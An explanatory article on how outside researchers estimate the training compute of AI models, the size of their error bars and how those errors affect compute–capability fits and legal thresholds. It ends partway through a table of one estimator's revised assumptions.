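# Measurement error in public estimates of AI training compute, and what it does to compute–capability fits

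## Training compute, test scores and the line drawn between them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has risen steeply since about 2010, and models have become far more capable over the same period. Researchers often plot the two together, with each model as a dot placed horizontally by its training compute and vertically by its test score. A line fitted through the dots, called a compute–capability fit, gives the typical gain in score for a given increase in compute. The European Union and California also use amounts of training compute to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties. But companies have not published the compute for most leading models. Outside researchers estimate it, sometimes from little evidence, so a dot can be well to the left or right of its correct position.

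### Operations and orders of magnitude

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. Compute is a total number of FLOP and should not be confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second.

Most public figures for training compute follow the conventions for counting FLOP in *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to its database of notable AI models. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. It does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the two differ in usefulness and in the resources they require.

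GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros) to train. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. On an ordinary axis one metre long that ended at 10^26, GPT-3 would sit three millimetres from zero, with almost every earlier model close beside it. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, so a threefold difference is about half an order of magnitude and a thirtyfold difference is about one and a half.

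### Where the number six comes from

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Its tokens are the pieces of text it reads, some whole words and some fragments. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI on a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

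Parameters and tokens are enough for a good approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the full derivation. Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the parameters are the entries in those matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so the forward pass takes 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters.

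The computer then compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and works backwards to find how each parameter should change. Suppose a layer turns incoming numbers X into outputs Y by means of a parameter matrix W, so that Y = XW, and let L be the model's error. The backward pass needs two matrix products:

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y)

∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ

The product for W gives the correction to the layer's own parameters, and the product for X passes the error signal back to the previous layer. Each takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N operations per token and the whole cycle takes 6N. The first layer is an exception because no earlier layer needs an error signal, so Epoch AI counts its backward pass as taking the same number of operations as its forward pass, rather than twice as many. This makes little difference in a model with dozens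 of layers.

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took nearly twice the compute, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute.

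The formula is a minor source of error when N and D are known. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted operations layer by layer for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's. The gap was wider for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 operations, Gopher's developers reported 5.76 × 10^23, and Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 6.3 × 10^23. The highest of these figures is still only a tenth of an order of magnitude above the lowest.

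The rule leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its context, and this part grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, a model with layers about 8,000 numbers wide would use as much compute on this part as on everything else when trained on passages of about 64,000 tokens. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, N must be the number of parameters active for each token, and using the advertised total will overstate the compute, possibly by a lot.

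Small discrepancies can still change the slope of a fitted line if they vary with model size. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports fits to the same training runs under several counting formulas, and the slopes differ. The slope was steepest when embeddings were counted, because they take up a larger share of the compute in small models than in large ones. If every total were too low by the same factor, the line would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope.

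### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The rule suits pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further, and since late 2024 much of that effort has gone into reinforcement learning. Here the model attempts problems, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

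Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count from outside the lab. The model has to write its attempts before anyone can score them, and each token takes a forward pass of about 2N operations, even in attempts that contribute nothing to the final model. Epoch AI therefore treats this stage as heavy in inference, which means running a model to produce output. The total depends on how many attempts the developer generated and how long they were, which outsiders can't work out from the size of the model or its text collection. Leaving this compute out mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small part of training, but it is now less safe to assume that it is small. Kourabi and Patel (2026), industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the labs were intent on scaling up reinforcement-learning compute.

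### Benchmarks and combined indexes

The vertical axis shows a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right. This scale has a floor and a ceiling, because random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to score higher.

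Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s sets how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With s at 1, a model two units above that difficulty scores 88%, and one four units above it scores 98%. The same two-unit improvement therefore adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the test but only 10 near the top. A chart that uses a single benchmark will show progress slowing as models approach the ceiling, whether or not it has slowed.

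A combined index is meant to avoid this problem. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then estimated the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that together best reproduced those scores. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, but the method works because many models have scores on several benchmarks, and these overlaps link easy old benchmarks to hard new ones. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now built from 41 benchmarks.

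Putting everything on one scale makes sense only if different tests rank models in roughly the same order, which they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ho and colleagues point out, however, that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

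Epoch AI fixed the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the values are meaningful only relative to each other, and a model's value can change when new results enter the calculation even if nobody has retested it. Each value also has an uncertainty interval. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, has a value of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Claude Fable 5, from June, has 162.5, which is too close to tell which model is more capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection. As with IQ, the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, and ten points at one level may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points at another. That seems right, and it means that a straight line on a chart of the index is partly a product of how the index was built.

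### A line through five models

Take five invented models, each with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Height of the fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^22 | 94 | 100 | −6 |
| B | 10^23 | 122 | 110 | +12 |
| C | 10^24 | 117 | 120 | −3 |
| D | 10^25 | 124 | 130 | −6 |
| E | 10^26 | 143 | 140 | +3 |

The fitted line is the one that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible, a miss being the vertical distance from a dot to the line. Its equation is:

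score = 120 + 10 × (log₁₀ C − 24)

The slope is 10, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of ten index points on average. The scatter, which is the spread of the dots around the line, is typically about seven points. Some of it reflects real differences between models. For example, model B scores higher than model C with a tenth of the compute, and its developer may have had better data or methods.

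Correlation measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. It is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when every dot lies on a rising line. Here it is 0.90, and its square, 0.81, is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. Slope and correlation can change independently. If every miss in the table were twice as large, the slope would still be 10, but the correlation would fall to 0.72.

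There is good reason to expect a relationship between training compute and test scores. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, fell smoothly as compute rose, by about 11% for each tenfold increase when the compute was used efficiently. But they trained all their models themselves in much the same way, whereas released models come from companies that use different data and methods. Epoch AI notes that compute predicts benchmark scores less well across released models, although the two remain correlated.

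The fit matters to law because it can also be used to estimate compute from a score. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). On the invented chart, these thresholds correspond to fitted scores of 130 and 140.

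### Who knows the numbers

The compute column in the invented table is exact, but for real models only the developers could fill it in exactly. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for Our World in Data, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue that the companies already have these figures and could release them at any time. Most of the dots on their chart of notable models since 1950 are indirect estimates from Epoch AI, which gives each one a confidence grade. Ritchie and colleagues warn that some could be off by a factor of 30 or more. An error of that size would move a dot by about one and a half orders of magnitude, more than a third of the distance from model A to model E.

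*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), a companion piece, reports that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers cannot even estimate their training compute, and that most of the missing models are frontier models. On a separate timeline of the leading models, none has a compute figure that its developer reported directly, and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough outside estimate.

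## How outside researchers estimate compute and set error bars

Epoch AI's database lists 3,731 AI models and has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. Where a developer has published the total, Epoch AI copies it. Otherwise, its researchers count operations if they know the model's structure and the amount of training data, or calculate compute from the chips and the training time if they know those. If they can't use either method, they can estimate compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because the hardware calculation usually needs a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

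### Counting operations

Epoch AI illustrates counting with the translation model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model has six pairs of layers. Each pair contains three attention steps, which take about 2.6 million FLOP per token each, and two ordinary layers, which take about 17 million each, for a total of about 250 million across the six pairs. A final layer, which picks a word from a vocabulary of 30,000, adds 61 million, so a forward pass takes about 310 million FLOP per token. The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps in batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens, and then by three to include the backward pass, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

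The shortcut from the previous section, six times parameters times tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18 for the same model, about 37% more. Most of the gap comes from two embedding tables, which hold about 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters. Looking up a word in a table takes no multiplication, but the shortcut counts six operations per token for every parameter in it. Without the tables, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. Embeddings are a much smaller share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so including them causes less error there.

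### When parameters and tokens are undisclosed

For most recent leading models, the formula introduces little error compared with the numbers that go into it. GLM-4, a 2024 model from the Chinese company now called Z.ai, is a fairly typical case. Its developers disclosed that they trained it on ten trillion tokens but gave no parameter count. Epoch AI noted a speculative, unsourced estimate of 200 billion parameters, which it said seemed plausible. Multiplying six by 200 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch's database. If the model had 100 billion parameters, the estimate would be half as large.

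Mixture-of-experts models leave room for a bigger mistake. DeepSeek-V2, another Chinese model from 2024, has 236 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 21 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives an estimate of 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while using the total would give 1.1 × 10^25, eleven times too much. DeepSeek published both counts, so outsiders can use the right one. When a company publishes neither, they have to guess both the model's size and the fraction of it that is active.

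Dataset size can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for the people who fill in the records, defines it as the number of distinct examples. Training on the same text four times takes four times the compute of training on it once, but the recorded dataset size is the same. The calculation therefore has to include the number of passes, known as epochs, which the database has for only 22% of models. The guide also measured text for language models in words. Treating those word counts as tokens in the formula would underestimate compute by nearly 30% at the ratio of 1.4 tokens per word in Kaplan and colleagues' dataset.

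### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model itself:

C = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations the chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run reached. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs.

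Its example is ImageGPT, a model for generating images that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being one day's work by one of Nvidia's V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that the training used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 0.3. With 86,400 seconds in a day, this comes to:

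2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Both assumptions could be wrong. The table below changes them in turn, using the V100's peak of about 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers.

| Assumed number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 125 × 10^12 | 0.3 | 8.1 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit | 125 × 10^12 | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 32-bit | 15.7 × 10^12 | 0.3 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
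| 32-bit | 15.7 × 10^12 | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10^21 |

Raising the assumed utilisation from 0.3 to 0.5, the bottom and top of the usual range, increases the estimate by two thirds, or 0.22 orders of magnitude. Assuming 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic lowers it eightfold, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI counts all operations alike, but the number format still matters because it determines how many operations the chips could have performed in the time. The realistic gap between formats is probably somewhat smaller than eightfold, since chips tend to get closer to their peak when the peak is lower. Even so, the estimate for 16-bit at 0.3 utilisation is nearly five times the estimate for 32-bit at 0.5.

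Researchers can often infer the number format from the date. Epoch AI says developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019, and it assumed ImageGPT used 16-bit numbers because a large company trained it in 2020. Some developers have since moved to 8-bit numbers, so the format can again be uncertain, though the difference in peak speed is smaller. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, about 1.5 times as much.

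Estimators almost always have to assume a value for utilisation. The database records one for only 63 of 3,731 models, and published values can refer to different measures. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that contribute to the trained model, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts everything the chips did, including extra work such as recalculating intermediate values to save memory. Epoch AI prefers the model measure, and an estimator who used the hardware measure by mistake would overestimate the total.

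The usual utilization range may also be too high for some runs. Denain and Wu assumed 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining on H800s, which have slower memory and slower connections than the H100s that American companies use. They assumed lower values for reinforcement learning, because generating answers uses chips inefficiently. The main text of their article gives 0.05 to 0.20, while the appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10. Both ranges are guesses, and their midpoints differ by more than a factor of two.

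Sometimes an estimator can use both methods on the same model. For Llama 2-70B, released in 2023, Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, 70 billion parameters and one pass over two trillion tokens. With an assumed utilisation of 0.40, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The counting method gives 8.4 × 10^23, only 9% more. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it depends partly on the choice of 0.40, since 0.30 would have given 5.8 × 10^23. It may be better to use the comparison to estimate utilisation. If the count is right, Meta's was about 0.43, which is useful evidence for estimating other runs.

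When a company has said what a model cost to train, researchers can divide that cost by the hourly price of a chip to get the number of chip-hours. The rest of the calculation is the same. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large, a French model, from its training cost and a cloud provider's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". Because that phrase is so vague, the resulting estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of about nine.

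### Working back from test scores

Many companies have disclosed neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, but almost all of them publish test scores. Epoch AI's third method uses the compute–capability fit in reverse, estimating a model's training compute from its scores.

The researchers start with models whose training compute they know and collect those models' scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute. To estimate an unknown model's compute, they read off the value that matches its score on each curve and take the median. They combine this estimate with any available evidence about the developer's hardware.

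Developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older, less efficient models would greatly overestimate the compute used to train a good new one. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI therefore limited the comparison to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others and whose developers had probably become more efficient. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computation while answering and may have a different relationship between training compute and score.

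Epoch AI tested the method by withholding a model's known compute, estimating it from the model's scores, and comparing the estimate with the known figure.

| Model or family left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
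| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high. That is a decent result for a method that uses no information about how a model was made, but seven estimates are a small sample, and every model in the test has published weights. Epoch AI needs the method for closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies may be more efficient than the developers in the test, in which case the estimates will tend to be too high. None of the test models used more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the test doesn't measure accuracy above that level.

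Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta reported as using slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It concluded that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 had probably used more than 10^25, because people preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had more hardware than Meta. This comparison supports a guess about whether a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI gives no figure for either model.

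Plotting benchmark scores against compute is circular when the compute was estimated from those scores. Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude such estimates from any study of the relationship between scores and compute, and the database labels each estimate by method so that analysts can identify them.

### What counts as training compute

Two estimators who agree on every fact about a model can still publish different totals if they count different things. Epoch AI counts pretraining, later fine-tuning, and the compute of any existing model that the developer built on. If a small company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B for a week, the resulting model's total is therefore at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it from Meta's training. Epoch's field for training time leaves out the time spent on the earlier model, so an estimate based on that time and the number of chips would cover only the small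 company's share.

Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models do not count toward a model's training compute, although they make up most of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Including experiments can also change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

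Until the techniques behind reasoning models appeared around September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (all the training that follows), according to the same article. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for that year, it put the extra training for the o-series of reasoning models at 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. Even 30% would raise the total by only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. But by one estimate in the GPT-5 article, this kind of training is growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon become a large part of the total.

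If a large model writes the training text for a small model, the small model's total could include the compute used to write that text, and perhaps some of the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI treats this question as unsettled. DataHub, which hosts a copy of Epoch AI's data from March 2026, lists separate fields for post-training compute and for compute used for synthetic data or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Separate fields seem like the sensible solution because analysts can then choose which total to use, provided the figures are available.

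*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) counts only pretraining compute in its plots of test results for several companies' models. In December 2026, Anthropic gave an upper limit for the compute of most of its models from that year. That limit also covers reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A company's figure and an outside estimate are comparable only if both cover the same stages of training.

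### How errors combine

The inputs to each formula are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Logarithms turn this into addition:

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

Suppose an estimator is 90% sure that the true number of parameters is within a factor of two of the estimate, and 90% sure that the number of tokens is within a factor of three. On a base-10 logarithmic scale these intervals extend 0.30 and 0.48 on either side. If the two errors are independent, one will often partly cancel the other. For bell-shaped errors, the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squares:

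√(0.30² + 0.48²) = 0.56

This corresponds to a factor of about 3.7. If the errors are fully correlated, so that an estimate that is too high on parameters is always too high on tokens as well, the widths simply add to 0.78, a factor of six. The general rule is:

w_C² = w_N² + w_D² + 2ρ × w_N × w_D

Here each w is the width of an interval on the logarithmic scale, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, from −1 to 1. When ρ is 0.5, the factor is 4.8.

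Estimators can easily introduce a strong correlation between the errors in N and D by accident. Chinchilla was trained on twenty tokens per parameter, and an estimator who knows only a model's size might assume the same ratio. The formula then becomes C = 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N², so a parameter count that is wrong by a factor of two makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of four. The correlation is negative if good evidence about the chips fixes the total compute, because a larger model must then have seen fewer tokens, and the errors in N and D offset each other. At a correlation of −1, the two intervals in the example would leave an uncertainty of only a factor of 1.5.

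The same rule works for hardware. Epoch AI had better evidence about the computers behind GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, than about its parameters or data. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, with both ranges running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Vladimir_Nesov, who posts compute estimates on LessWrong, calculates that one H100 does about 10^21 FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the low ends of the two ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.5 × 10^26. But both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, and treating them as independent narrows the range to about 1.5–4.5 × 10^26. Uncertainty about utilisation would widen it again.

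Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, from around mid-2025, gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10^25, apparently inferred from its test scores. This is about a quarter of the middle of the hardware range and well below its lower end, so at least one of the two estimates must be further off than the uncertainty in its inputs would explain. The hardware evidence seems more reliable because it concerns the training run itself, but the estimate based on it would also be wrong if OpenAI used only part of the cluster.

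Errors can also be shared between models. Denain and Wu simulated uncertainty by drawing random values for utilisation and chip prices 50,000 times and recalculating the result each time. In each draw they used the same pretraining utilisation for all the models, reasoning that it depends mostly on the state of the industry at the time. If that is right, a wrong guess about utilisation moves a whole group of estimates in the same direction, and adding more models does not average the error away.

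Some compute estimates are based on estimates for other models, so errors in the earlier estimates carry through to the later ones. Inflection AI disclosed that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, reasoning that the model outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, and so had probably used at least as much compute. The chain for Claude Opus 4 was longer. Epoch AI started with a likely range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and argued that Opus 4 was larger still. It settled on 1.5 × 10^26, within a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

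### Confidence grades

Most entries in the database have a grade rather than a calculation like the one for GPT-4.5. Each grade stands for a 90% interval, meaning that the true value should lie within a given factor of the estimate nine times out of ten. Analysts who want to allow for error in a fitted line usually need a standard deviation instead, and converting to one requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. They commonly assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. Because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the error is the logarithm of the factor divided by 1.645.

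| Grade | 90% interval, either way | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Interval around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 0.29 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 0.61 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 0.91 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

The factor applies in both directions, so for a Speculative entry the top of the interval is almost a thousand times the bottom. The log-normal assumption is convenient but questionable for some kinds of mistake. For example, confusing total with active parameters shifts an estimate by a factor of ten or so in a single jump, which a bell curve describes poorly.

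Epoch AI assigns the grades according to which parts of an estimate required assumptions and how much each assumption could matter. If utilisation is the only unknown, the estimate is Confident, because the range from 0.3 to 0.5 is well within a factor of three. Epoch AI's example of Likely is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported training it for a week on one V100, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. The missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI's example of Speculative is GPT-4, whose estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. According to the database's public page, Speculative entries can also rest on leaks, test scores, or a developer's mention of "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

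The grades are coarse. MedBERT's compute is uncertain by a factor of four, which implies a standard deviation of 0.37, but its grade implies 0.61. Each grade also covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and reflects the least certain of those recorded. If a model's compute is known exactly but its dataset size is a rough guess, its grade will overstate the uncertainty in its compute. The Confident grade includes both totals copied from technical reports, which have almost no error, and estimates that could be off by a factor of three. Applying a standard deviation of 0.29 to all of them will overstate the error in the best-documented models.

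Epoch AI's older guide defined its confidence grades in words. Confident meant that an estimate needed no significant assumptions, Likely that it needed some, and Speculative that it used several that could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the switch to 90% intervals to June 2024 and lists no regrading of existing entries, so some old labels may still reflect the verbal definitions. Both the verbal definitions and the intervals require someone to judge how wrong an assumption might be.

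Epoch AI's publications are not entirely consistent about this. Its public page describes Confident records as accurate within a factor of three, but does not mention that one in ten should fall outside that range. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels, including High-precision and Low-precision, which do not match the grades neatly. GPT-4 is labeled Low-precision on the list, although Speculative is also one of the list's labels. A version of GLM-4 is labeled High-precision at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The database note has the same figure, calculated from an unsourced parameter count, with a grade of Likely.

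Epoch AI has sometimes given narrower ranges for particular models than the grades would suggest. Its study of OpenAI's spending put GPT-4o between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 10% chance that the value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Under the log-normal assumption, this range implies a standard deviation of 0.27, slightly less than for a Confident entry, even though OpenAI has not disclosed the model's compute. The range for Sora Turbo, from 10^24 to 10^26, implies 0.78. Ranges like these are better to use than the grades where they exist, because they reflect the evidence about one model.

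Researchers can check whether the true values fall inside the intervals nine times out of ten only if developers disclose those values. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Other estimators

Nobody else whose estimates appear here gives a standard error bar for each model. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4's pretraining at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. One of its several estimates, based on reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, is 2.2 × 10^25. The post shows how much these estimates differ but gives no interval. Vladimir_Nesov states the utilisation and number format behind a figure, so that readers can substitute their own, but does not say how likely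 those values are. McKenzie and colleagues had no compute figure for GPT-4 and declined to guess one, so they put its results at the side of their charts, off the compute axis.

Agreement between two trackers is good evidence only when they started from different facts. The estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 for GPT-4 are close, but both depend on unofficial reports about the same training run, so both could be wrong if those reports were wrong. Trackers also borrow from each other. The Epoch Database Guide credits several other lists as places where Epoch AI found models, including a directory of language models by the researcher Stella Biderman and a catalogue from Stanford University.

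## How estimates compare with what companies have disclosed

Companies rarely publish compute figures that outsiders can check their earlier estimates against. The latest disclosure came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish of Anthropic posted on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said people tend to overestimate the figure, and acknowledged that publishing it carried a competitive disadvantage, IT之家 reported.

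Some news reports, such as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), attribute the statement to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, but it comes from McCandlish's post. The confusion probably arose because, on the same day, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), replying to a similar chart from OpenAI. Loss can fall because a developer used more compute or because it found better methods, so outsiders can't convert a loss curve into FLOP unless they know how efficient the developer's methods are.

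### What Anthropic's figure leaves open

McCandlish gave only an upper limit, which fits a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP as well as one trained with a hundredth of that. McCandlish also said "most", so there may be exceptions, which could well be the largest models, and did not say which models were under the limit.

McCandlish gave no accounting method in the original post but later said on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Other accounting choices could still affect the figure. If Anthropic built a 2026 release by continuing to train an older model, it might have counted only the new training, whereas Epoch AI would also count the older model's training compute. If a small Claude model was trained on the outputs of a larger one, Anthropic might or might not have counted the compute used to generate those outputs.

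In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir_Nesov tried to work out which models the statement covers. Nesov thought it was consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. On this reading, the models below that limit probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. The guess is reasonable, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

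### How one estimate changed

Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 series. If the statement covers those models, the guess was more than three times too high. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov revised several of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation | 0.6–0.7 | About 0.4 |
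| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Computing hardware, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

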